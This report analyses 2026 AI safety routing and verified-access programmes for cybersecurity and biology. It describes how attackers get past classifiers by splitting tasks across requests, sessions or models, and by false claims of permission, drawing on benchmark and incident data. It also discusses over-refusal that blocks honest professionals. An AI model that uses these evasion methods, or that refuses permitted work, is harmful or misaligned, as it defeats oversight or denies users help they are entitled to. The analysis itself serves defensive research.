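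Talos recommends that organisations measure how often their models refuse requests and prepare an alternative. One of its proposals is a gateway that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to an unrestricted model that the organisation controls. This reverses the provider's safeguard, since the most sensitive requests go to the model with the fewest limits. An organisation can justify this more easily than a provider can because it knows who its analysts are, but it then has to prevent misuse by its own staff and agents.

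Anthropic's published position answers part of this criticism. Its rules count incident response and malware analysis as benign, so it would regard blocks on them as side effects of a safety margin that it can narrow. It also invites security organisations to apply for access to Mythos. Neither helps a team that discovers the problem during an attack, so security teams should test their usual tasks beforehand and apply for access if necessary.

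### Repairing the biology classifier

Loukides explains the trade-off between misses and wrong flags with the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of harmful requests a classifier catches against the share of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Changing the threshold only moves the classifier along its curve, but retraining can produce a better curve. Anthropic tried this with Fable 5's biology classifier and released the result on August 7, 2026, about two months after launch.

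The staff revised the classifier's written rules using comments from experts inside and outside the company, retrained the classifier on new examples, and tested it on harmful and harmless requests.

After the update, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests across its products. The company expected the biggest difference in everyday health and education, such as interpreting lab results or understanding symptoms, and said that doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks. Most of Osmani's examples should now reach Fable. It is harder to predict whether his clinical trial calculator will, because Anthropic still diverts professional drug development.

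A new classifier can reduce fallbacks both by wrongly flagging fewer requests and by missing requests it should flag. Suppose the old classifier flagged 1,000 requests, of which 100 deserved it, and the new one flags 150. If the new one still catches all 100, wrong flags have dropped from 900 to 50. If it catches only 50 of them, wrong flags have dropped from 900 to 100, and 50 requests that should have been diverted reach the strong model. Total flags fall by 85% in both cases. Anthropic said the new classifier would still "generally" flag harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring, but a figure would make it more so.

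Cybersecurity improved later, with new versions of the model. The table lists the reductions that Anthropic reported.

| Date | Change | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | New biology classifier for Fable 5 | About 85% fewer fallbacks | None reported |
| September 2026 | Release of Fable 5.1 | 85% fewer interventions | Roughly 60% fewer per session for some users |
| November 2026 | Fable 5.2 compared with Fable 5.1 | About 40% fewer blocks | About 60% fewer blocks |

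The two 85% figures for biology probably describe the same improvement, so multiplying them would be a mistake. The September figures come from Axios, which also spoke to Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to fix the problem as well as a duty to its users.

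Pogorelec reports an overall reduction of 55% in blocks for Fable 5.2 across the Claude app, Claude Code and Cowork. If all the blocks were for either cybersecurity or biology, about three quarters of those on Fable 5.1 would have been for cybersecurity. That would make cybersecurity the more urgent field for further work, at least by volume.

All these figures are relative, and none measures the rate of wrong diversions for people who work in a restricted field. In biology, the August repair mainly helped people who were never close to dangerous work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so a virologist may have noticed little change. Anthropic promised professional biologists a separate way to access its strongest models.

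## Giving approved professionals a less restricted model

The text of a request doesn't show whether the sender has a laboratory's approval or a client's permission, so better classifiers can give only limited help to virologists and penetration testers. With verified access, the provider assesses the customer as well as the request. It confirms who they are and what work they do, then gives them a model with fewer restrictions.

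The earlier threshold rule shows why this can be reasonable. Under that rule, the provider should divert a request when the probability of harm exceeds C / (C + H), where C is the loss to an honest user and H is the harm that diversion prevents. Suppose H is 99 times C for requests to write an exploit, so the cutoff is 1%. If 5% of these requests from the general public are malicious, but only 0.1% of those from vetted customers are, the provider should divert the public's requests and answer the vetted customers'. For help with extortion, C is almost zero because no honest customer needs it, so the provider should refuse everybody.

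### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, requires them to secure their accounts, and has them attest that their work is legal. It then monitors what they do.

Blue is meant for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to incidents. When OpenAI introduced the tier in August 2026, it removed the system-level cyber guardrails (the filters around the model) from GPT-5.6 Sol for Blue customers. Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, including penetration testing and exploit development, and gives access to the specialist models.

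OpenAI has since become more cautious about Blue. On its help page, it now promises "reduced refusals" but adds that most existing safeguards still apply. The newest general models keep their standard safeguards for Blue customers, as the table shows for November 2026.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
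| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Access after a separate approval |

A hospital's incident response team with Blue access therefore has to choose between OpenAI's strongest general model and one that is less likely to refuse. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue customers who use Astra.

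GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, 2026, shows why OpenAI wants separate approval for some models. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, while GPT-5.6-Cyber is rated "High". *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI first offered the model to a small group of Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks.

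### The filter and the model's own refusals

OpenAI's August 2026 test of advanced cybersecurity requests also included an older specialist model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A request to Sol must get past both an external filter and the model's own training to refuse. Blue access removed the filter and raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, while the further training that turned Sol into GPT-5.6-Cyber raised it by more than 90 points. In one published example, a user asked for a tool to bypass the protection on passwords stored on a Mac. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, but GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did Sol both with and without its filter.

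The filter may do more than the half-point difference suggests. Out of 1,000 such requests, Sol would answer 20 without the filter and 15 with it, so the filter would stop a quarter of the requests that Sol would otherwise answer. It might also flag most of the other 980, but the test can't show this because Sol refuses them anyway. OpenAI could measure the filter better by placing it in front of GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses so little that nearly every block would come from the filter. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't give the number of requests, so the half-point difference may be due to chance.

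The test is also a weak measure of how useful Blue is to defenders, because its requests are the kind OpenAI reserves for Red. Blue's completion rate on malware analysis or incident response would be more informative.

Switching off a provider's filter isn't always enough for customers who need exploits, since even a specialist model may refuse too much. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June to make it more permissive, but security researchers still ran into persistent refusals. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber addresses their complaint.

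A less restricted model isn't always more capable. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat OpenAI's other models at every task, but OpenAI's own results include exceptions, such as its test of finding and reporting flaws. On ExploitBench, Sol with Blue access did best when each attempt was limited to 300 turns. GPT-6 Cyber has a clearer advantage. OpenAI says it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

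### Limiting where the permission applies

An approval for Blue covers a particular person or service, in a particular workspace or API project, for particular models and products. OpenAI doesn't extend it to the whole company because only a few employees may test the company's security. After approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for the right people or projects. OpenAI forbids customers to resell the access or use it in products for their own customers.

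With earlier models, an API request that didn't name a Daybreak tier used the highest tier available to the customer. For GPT-6.1 Terra, a general-purpose model, OpenAI made the standard safeguards the default, so a developer with Red approval must request reduced refusals explicitly. A forgotten setting is therefore less likely to reduce restrictions on ordinary traffic, but the change offers little protection against someone who has stolen the developer's credentials.

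GPT-6 Cyber is better protected against the use of stolen keys. Its API accepts requests only from network addresses on the customer's approved list, so a stolen key doesn't work from any other address. The list helps much less if the attacker works for the customer or has already broken into its network.

*OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes further controls on the model, including stricter identity checks and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when someone asks for high-risk work.

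OpenAI also keeps monitoring approved customers. If suspicious activity on the API passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to the model. Customers can label each of their users with an identifier, which allows OpenAI to suspend one person after warnings and a human review. Without those labels, the whole organisation may lose access. Customers can appeal to regain access before the seven-day suspension ends, but a security team could still lose the model while responding to an attack, when it needs it most.

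### Anthropic's three tiers

Because Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, Anthropic doesn't have to train and test a separate cybersecurity model. But changing only the safeguards doesn't remove the model's own tendency to refuse. Anthropic warns approved customers that the model may still refuse some requests and that the classifiers may wrongly flag some.

Until October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet models and had a single level of access. Mythos was mostly reserved for Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that secure critical software. The programme now has three levels of access and covers Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

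| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None set |

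Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the target because of high demand. An applicant who qualifies only for a lower tier gets that tier while the review continues.

The evidence Anthropic asks for depends on the tier. An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government identity document, describes their security work, and may have to take a live photograph. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. Smaller firms without these can instead show that they have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and have done recent work for a client. A company's own red team must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

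In every tier, Anthropic bans uses such as extortion, physical damage, election interference and the mass destruction of data. An approved team may use Claude to test a power grid with the operator's permission, but not to damage one.

Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. Biomedical organisations apply for Mythos through a separate life sciences programme. Separating the two fields makes sense because they involve very different skills and evidence. A penetration tester can point to a client who owns the system and accepts the risk. Nobody can give similar permission for work that could release a dangerous pathogen, so a reviewer must rely more on the laboratory's competence and oversight.

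According to Shao, Google's Fairwind Program similarly gives vetted cybersecurity defenders Gemini 4 Argon, one of the company's most advanced models, without the cyber guardrails.

### Giving out results instead of the model

Many defenders only want a list of flaws and fixes, so they don't need to use a specialist model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, since a malicious user can try to steer the model. A customer who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity to do so.

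Anthropic applied this idea to Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes. In August 2026, Anthropic began running the scans on Mythos 5 for customers on its Enterprise plan, including those without direct access to Mythos. The tool returns findings with severity ratings, and a person must approve each fix.

Security firms can also use a less restricted model on behalf of their clients. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff use Claude and give the client a finished report. Each service needs its own approval. Anthropic also now accepts applications for defensive products in which customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar programme. Partners such as Accenture, CrowdStrike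 and Cisco can use Blue or Red in their services, but only the partners have access to the model.

These arrangements extend the benefit to many organisations that would never pass a Red review or want to undergo one. Some danger remains, because a list of unrepaired flaws is useful to an attacker even without an exploit. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, so its safety depends partly on preventing people from scanning code they don't own. A partner can also be deceived about who owns a system, but it should be more likely than a classifier to notice, because it can speak to the client and check the contract.

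### When the wrong person has access

A less restricted model does more harm than a standard one if someone misuses it. Someone could steal an approved account or borrow one from a colleague. A criminal could apply under false pretences, or an approved employee could abuse their access.

Account theft becomes more likely as a programme grows. Suppose each approved user has a 0.1% chance per year of having their account stolen, independently of the others. An organisation with 75 users then has about a 7% chance of at least one theft in a year (1 − 0.999⁷⁵). With 25 users, the chance is about 2.5%. If 1,000 organisations each had 75 users, the provider should expect 75 thefts a year. Limiting the number of users reduces each organisation's risk, but good account security matters more because it lowers the risk for every user.

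OpenAI now requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, and it disables passwords and text-message codes on their accounts. Anthropic requires users in its two higher tiers to use login methods that resist phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into revealing their login details. Users in the Defense tier have until December 15, 2026, to do the same and to stop using long-lived API keys. Until then, their keys must expire within seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most.

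False applications are harder to assess from outside. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public register and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. These checks would stop a casual liar. A patient criminal group could still create a real company and hire real testers, though this takes time and money and leaves a trail for investigators.

Speed is another difficulty, since honest applicants want a quick decision. AppSec Santa (2026) published an independent security researcher's account of being blocked by Claude one morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. Such quick help is encouraging, but it also suggests that the review at that time involved little investigation. Anthropic now gives individuals access only to its lowest tier, which limits the access they can gain through a hasty decision.

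Identity checks do little against insiders, who can pass them using their real identities. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers and allows organisations to add only members of the team named in the application. Organisations attest to these controls themselves, so a careless or dishonest one might not carry them out.

Both companies therefore depend on monitoring to catch misuse by approved users. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires customers to let Anthropic retain their data. Some customers are exempt, which leaves Anthropic with less data to examine if it later suspects misuse.

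Defenders don't always welcome the monitoring. Johnson reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI told Blue users it would use data from sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Many feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with their businesses. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, said that users could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. His explanation is reasonable, because a provider can't investigate misuse without records. But the original message described a much broader use, and security researchers had good reason to object.

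An approved user can also do damage unintentionally if the model goes beyond the systems it has permission to test. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in to make it better at staying within limits, which *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents as one of the model's main improvements. The company also advises customers to run security work in isolated environments and have an automated reviewer check risky actions before the agent takes them, precautions that matter more when the model rarely refuses.

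### Who is left out

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new source of power, because AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. OpenAI had raised a similar concern in April 2026, when a representative told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). At the time, the company was limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, though it promised broader access later.

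Verified access always excludes someone, so its fairness depends on how well its criteria match the risk. Independent researchers have the strongest complaint. They can't apply for Daybreak Red or Anthropic's Red Team Access, although OpenAI has made a few exceptions. A skilled independent researcher may be as trustworthy as a large company's employee, but has no employer to run background checks or manage their devices. Excluding them is understandable when a provider has little other evidence of trustworthiness, but it penalises them for their employment status.

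Anthropic's lowest tier gives approved professionals more than OpenAI's does. Anthropic's tier, Defense Access, lets an individual use Mythos 5.2 for tasks such as malware analysis and checking whether a flaw is real. OpenAI's, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals only on the company's less advanced general models. Neither tier is intended for developing exploits, which can be a problem for someone who has to prove to a sceptical vendor that a flaw is serious.

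Small firms can apply for the higher tiers, but the requirements are easier for large ones to meet. A new company with one excellent tester doesn't have the year of registration or the second certified tester that Anthropic asks for. A partner may be able to help, but the company would then depend on a larger competitor for the tools it needs.

Large companies rely on open-source software whose maintainers have no comparable security budget, as O'Shei (2026) points out in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*. Once similar models become widely available, those maintainers will face attackers who have them. Maintainers benefit when an approved company finds flaws in their projects and helps fix them, as OpenAI did with the Linux kernel, but smaller projects may never attract that attention. Anthropic lets maintainers apply for Defense Access and has set up a fund with $35 million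 in Claude credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits could pay for a lot of scanning, but people still have to review the results and install the fixes.

Foreign researchers may be excluded for reasons they can't change. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organisation operates in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These risks are real, since a government could order even a trustworthy company to share its access. But Anthropic decides on access to its highest tier with the US government, which has its own interests, so a defender in another country has little reason to see those decisions as neutral. The June 2026 suspension of Fable and Mythos had already shown how much access can depend on the US government. Anthropic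 says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including some outside the United States.

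## How dividing a task across requests gets past the check

People whom a provider would never approve for a less restricted model can still use the ordinary one and split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. This technique is called task splitting, or a decomposition attack in research papers. It exploits a weakness of single-request checks, which examine only the current request and its context.

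### A harmful whole made of harmless parts

Suppose a forbidden result depends on six parts, A to F. Honest users ask for each of these parts for various reasons, but hardly anyone needs all six. An attacker who collects all six can assemble the forbidden result. The classifier can't detect this from the request for A, because an honest user could have sent exactly the same words and no single request contains the harmful combination.

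A better classifier might recognise a disguised request, because it still asks for something harmful, but when a task is split, even a perfect classifier would be right to let A through.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) defines the problem formally. In slightly simplified notation, let I be the set of operations that the task requires, and let Cap(B) be the operations that an ideal answer to request B would supply. Splitting succeeds when

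Cap(B₁) ∪ Cap(B₂) ∪ … ∪ Cap(Bₙ) ⊇ I,

although no single Cap(B) contains all of I. The paper adds two conditions. The service must refuse the task when someone asks for it directly, and the attacker's own model must be unable to complete it without help. Otherwise the attacker would have no need to split the task, or no need for the protected model.

Meeting this definition is easier than carrying out a real attack. The paper therefore also measures "realized" success, which requires every answer to work and the assembled result to pass a test of the whole task.

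### How often a classifier would notice

If a task is split into k parts that each look like ordinary traffic, the classifier flags each part at its false positive rate, f. If the flags are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, the same formula used earlier for an honest user's chance of being wrongly flagged.

| False positive rate | Six-part task flagged at least once | Honest user flagged at least once in 40 requests |
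|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 33% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 87% |
| 32% | 90% | Almost 100% |

If the classifier flags 5% of harmless requests instead of 1%, the attacker still has nearly a three in four chance of finishing without a flag, while most honest users now get at least one. To have a 90% chance of flagging the attacker, the classifier would have to flag about a third of all harmless requests, or 13 of the honest user's 40. Under these assumptions, the user who sends the most requests is the most likely to be flagged, and that user is usually honest.

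Even these figures overstate how well the safeguard works, because the fallback model may answer a flagged part well enough for the task to continue. If only one of the six parts needs the strong model's ability, the safeguard can stop the task only if the classifier diverts that part, and the chance of that is 1% or 5%.

If the two assumptions fail, a flag could be more or less likely than estimated. Parts that concern security may fall within the safety margin. If the classifier flagged 30% of harmless requests there, six parts would have an 88% chance of triggering at least one flag, but security professionals would face the same 30% rate in their routine work. The parts may also resemble one another, so a classifier that passes the first tends to pass the rest. If all six always got the same verdict, the chance of a flag at a 1% false positive rate would be 1% instead of 5.9%.

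### DecompBench

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, June 2026) introduces DecompBench, a set of tests that measures how models respond to divided tasks. It contains 253 harmful tasks for AI agents working in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and chat. The tasks fall into eight categories, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. A language model divided each task into three to nine parts, with an average of six, for a total of 1,522.

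To check that the parts looked harmless, the researchers gave each one to three safety classifiers that had played no role in writing them. The classifiers received each part without the others or the original task, and on average labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the parts harmless. A person who judged a random sample of 150 parts agreed with each classifier on about 95% to 99% of them.

Each model received every task both as a single request and in parts sent one at a time. The researchers cleared the conversation after each part, so the model had no record of earlier requests, but it could still find the changes that earlier parts had made on the company's systems. A task counted as completed only if it produced every intended result, such as a new row in a database. A program could verify most of these results. A divided task counted as refused if the model declined any part.

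| Model | Refused whole | Refused when divided | Completed whole | Completed when divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

Refusals fell for all seven models in all eight categories. The refusal rates for divided tasks also fit the formula above. A model that refused about 1% of parts, independently of one another, would refuse about 6% of six-part tasks, as GPT-5-mini, Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5.3 did. Sol's 17% corresponds to about 3% per part. These models refused divided tasks about as rarely as one would expect if they responded only to the occasional suspicious part.

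Sol and Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller closed models, but only partly because they refused. Refusals accounted for about a third of Sol's failures and a quarter of Opus 5's. In the rest, the model tried the task and did not succeed. Kothamasu and colleagues read a selection of the runs and attribute these failures to overthinking. A later model that refused just as often but made fewer mistakes would probably complete more of the tasks.

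Mistakes give some protection because they accumulate over a divided task. A model that gets each part right 94% of the time completes all six parts 69% of the time, and at 87% per part it completes all six only 43% of the time. Those two results are close to the best and worst figures for the closed models in the table.

The researchers also tried the undivided tasks on a small Llama model whose safety training had been removed. It didn't refuse any of the tasks, but it couldn't complete them either. An attacker who wanted these results therefore needed a capable model, and the capable models refused nearly all the tasks until they were divided.

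DecompBench shows what happens when a harmful task can be divided into harmless parts. It can't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers designed theirs to be divisible. *Magnet* (2026) compared single requests, longer conversations and separate sessions in two scenarios, and found that splitting did not meaningfully raise the success rate for some models. It also distinguishes failures caused by refusals from failures where the model lost too much context to do the work. An attacker who reveals very little about the goal may get an answer that doesn't fit it.

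DecompBench may also understate the danger, because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, divided the tasks, and a stronger model might have done it better. The tests used the models' default safety settings and counted refusals, so they don't measure how a router like Fable's would perform. The low refusal rates are still a bad sign for such a router, since it also depends on recognising something suspicious in a request.

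### Combining models that are safe on their own

An attacker can get different parts of a task from different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, showed that people can misuse two models together even if each one is safe when tested alone. One model is safe because it refuses harmful work, and the other because it isn't capable enough to do much damage. The attacker gives the difficult but harmless parts of the task to the first and the easy but harmful parts to the second.

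Jones and colleagues tested this on tasks that included writing hacking scripts, inserting flaws into code and composing manipulative tweets. Combining the two models succeeded far more often than using either alone, sometimes ten times as often. The strong model never had to produce anything malicious, so it could have contributed even if its developer had trained it to refuse every malicious request.

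*Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) found that weaker models without safeguards could complete some harmful tasks by consulting stronger models. The weaker models had failed these tasks alone, and the stronger models had refused them outright.

These attackers in effect do their own routing, and they have more information than the provider because they know what the parts are for. The provider sends dangerous-looking requests to a weaker model, but the attacker may have planned to use a weaker model for those parts anyway, perhaps an open-weight one such as GLM-5.3 that no provider supervises. In that case, the diversion doesn't hinder the attack. How much the strong model contributes to the attack depends on how difficult the hardest harmless-looking part is.

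A developer who tests only whether Fable can complete an attack by itself will underestimate how much it helps attackers. A better test would measure how much further an attacker gets with both Fable and an open model than with the open model alone.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Attackers were already splitting tasks before providers began routing requests for safety. The best-documented case is a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) explains that the group behind it built software to divide each intrusion into technical tasks and assign them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The group's software, not Claude, kept track of the whole attack.

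The operators also falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so the case doesn't show how well splitting the task would have worked by itself.

The group had to get around Claude's safety training. Anthropic also already had classifiers for cyber misuse, which it improved after the campaign. Its report describes no fallback to another model, and Fable's router did not exist until June 2026, so the campaign was a failure of refusal and detection rather than routing.

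Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was so sustained. At its peak, the group's software made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. By then the group had broken into a handful of its targets.

The volume of requests gave Anthropic a sign of the attack that no single request contained. An attacker who needed only six answers and spread the requests over a week would leave much less evidence. Claude's errors also slowed the group. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

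### What criminals' own logs show

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs and related files from users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. AI coding tools record a user's prompts on the computer where they run, and some criminals exposed these records online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some of the users were writing malware, others were running fraud or other criminal operations with AI's help, and a third group was looking for vulnerabilities.

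Cisco Talos concluded that the models' guardrails gave little protection. Most of the criminals used simple methods, often just claiming to own a system or to have permission to attack it, and the model accepted these claims. Others split risky work across several sessions, which Talos found effective.

The most developed example is a toolkit called Hephaestus. Its operators split each campaign among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, none of which had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of organisations, mostly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected. Talos attributes this to guardrails judging each request on its own, so a small, innocuous fragment of an attack rarely triggers them.

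The models refused some requests. One asked for written permission before running an exploit against a live website, although the same user got help with other attacks after saying the site was theirs. Another model helped someone build a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website with traffic. It began to object as the purpose became clear, but it had already supplied the basic functions. A check that recognises an attack only after several requests can block later ones, but the user keeps the earlier answers.

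Beginners among them could produce malicious tools but struggled to improve or repair them, while experienced attackers built far more capable systems. Splitting a task probably also favours experienced attackers, because someone has to know which parts the task needs and notice when an answer is wrong. A ready-made toolkit reduces that advantage because the planning comes with the software.

The study is good evidence that criminals use these methods and sometimes succeed, but it can't show how often. Cisco Talos gives no total for the logs or the attempts in them, so nobody can calculate a success rate. Careful criminals are less likely to leave their records exposed, and Talos couldn't always tell criminals from legitimate testers.

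It is also unclear whether any of these people encountered a router. OpenAI began automatic fallback with GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on February 5, 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the Codex logs could be from after that date, but Talos doesn't date them or mention routing. Its conclusion about guardrails therefore applies to refusals and whatever other checks the providers were running, but doesn't show how well fallback worked.

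Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It reports that the operating model of the 2025 espionage campaign has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state agencies to individuals. The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse case involving either was a distillation attempt.

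The absence of known cases is only mildly encouraging for Fable's safeguards. After its suspension in June, Fable was available for about two of the nine months. Attackers with working tools built around Opus had little reason to switch to a model that would divert their more obvious requests. Investigators are also likely to miss a task split so well that no classifier flags any part of it, so Anthropic would see no known cases whether or not the safeguard was working.

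### When nothing is flagged, nothing is diverted

A request goes to the fallback model only if the classifier flags it. If the classifier passes every part of a divided task, the strong model answers every part, so the choice of fallback model makes no difference.

In the earlier example, the strong model's answer gave 100 units of uplift and the fallback model's gave 30. Fallback alone cut the average to 33.5 units when the classifier caught 95% of harmful requests. When a task is divided into parts that look harmless, the classifier flags them only at its false positive rate. If the uplift is spread evenly over the parts, a 5% rate leaves 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 30 = 96.5 units, and a 1% rate leaves 99.3. Blocking flagged parts outright would be little better, leaving 95 and 99 units. Safeguards on the fallback model would hardly help, because the parts would look harmless to them too.

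The true loss is somewhat smaller than this, because the attacker now has to plan how to divide the task, check the answers and combine them, which the strong model would otherwise have done.

Improving the classifier can make this evasion slightly easier. A classifier that wrongly flags fewer requests also flags fewer parts of a divided task, and one that judged every request perfectly would flag none. Anthropic designed Fable's cyber rules to let benign requests and many low-risk dual-use ones reach the strong model, so parts of a divided task that fit either description get through too.

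Critics of the wide safety margins of June 2026 mostly overlooked one justification for them, which is that they gave some protection against divided tasks. When Anthropic blocked almost all biology queries, it also blocked almost any part of a divided task that was recognisably about biology, however innocent it looked. The new classifier that lets people ask about cells and lab results gave up some of that protection. The change was still worthwhile, because the old rule turned away many honest people and did nothing about parts that didn't look like biology. But a developer who narrows a margin should count the lost protection as a drawback, and a test that uses only openly harmful requests will not reveal it.

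Routing still helps when an essential part of a task is itself restricted. Fable's classifiers should divert a request to write a working exploit, no matter what the attacker has already obtained. If an attack depends on an exploit that only a Mythos-level model can write, the attacker also has to split the writing of that exploit into requests that look harmless but still use the model's full ability. Some tasks may not be divisible in this way. Neither DecompBench nor the criminals' logs show how many are, and the proportion probably varies a good deal between writing exploits, planning intrusions and doing laboratory research.

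The check also works better when the parts arrive in one conversation. Because Fable's classifiers examine everything the model reads, evidence can build up until they flag the exchange. The same applies to an agent that carries out a long task in a single session. If the attacker asks for the parts in separate conversations, each check starts without the evidence from the others. To connect the conversations, the provider needs a history-based check, which also uses earlier requests by the same user or linked users.

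## Judging a user's requests together

A history-based check can catch a divided task even if every part looks harmless. To run one, the provider has to keep records about all its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

### From a record to a response

The provider keeps a record, which may hold whole conversations, only the most suspicious requests, or a short list of what the model has supplied. It links each new request to earlier ones, usually through the account, though it can also use payment details, network addresses or similarities in content. It then estimates what the linked requests add up to and chooses a response. It can slow the user down with an extra check, divert requests to a fallback model, suspend access, or send the case to a human reviewer.

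The provider can apply the same threshold rule to this estimate as it does to single requests. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and one kind of dual-use request is three times as common among attackers as among honest users. Each such request triples the odds that the sender is an attacker, so after n of them the odds are 3ⁿ to 9,999. The probability is 0.8% after four requests and 2.4% after five. The provider would therefore start diverting at the fifth request if it used the 1% cutoff from the earlier example. If it judged each request separately, it would estimate 0.03% every time and divert none of them.

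The same arithmetic would give a penetration tester who sent ten such requests an 86% chance of being an attacker. That figure is wrong because it treats each request as independent evidence, when someone whose job calls for one such request will usually send many. A history-based check that only counts sensitive requests will therefore single out professionals. A better check estimates whether the requests together form a harmful task.

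### Reading one conversation as it grows

Requests are easiest to link when they arrive in one conversation. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a moderator model, trained on human-labelled conversations, that looks for harmful intent spread over several turns and warns the main model. In tests on several models, the moderator cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks by 51.2%.

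The same year, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a lightweight monitor that tracks how a user's requests develop over a session. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that the monitor works when the user stays in one session under one identity, but point out that an attacker can reset its memory by starting a new session or switching identity.

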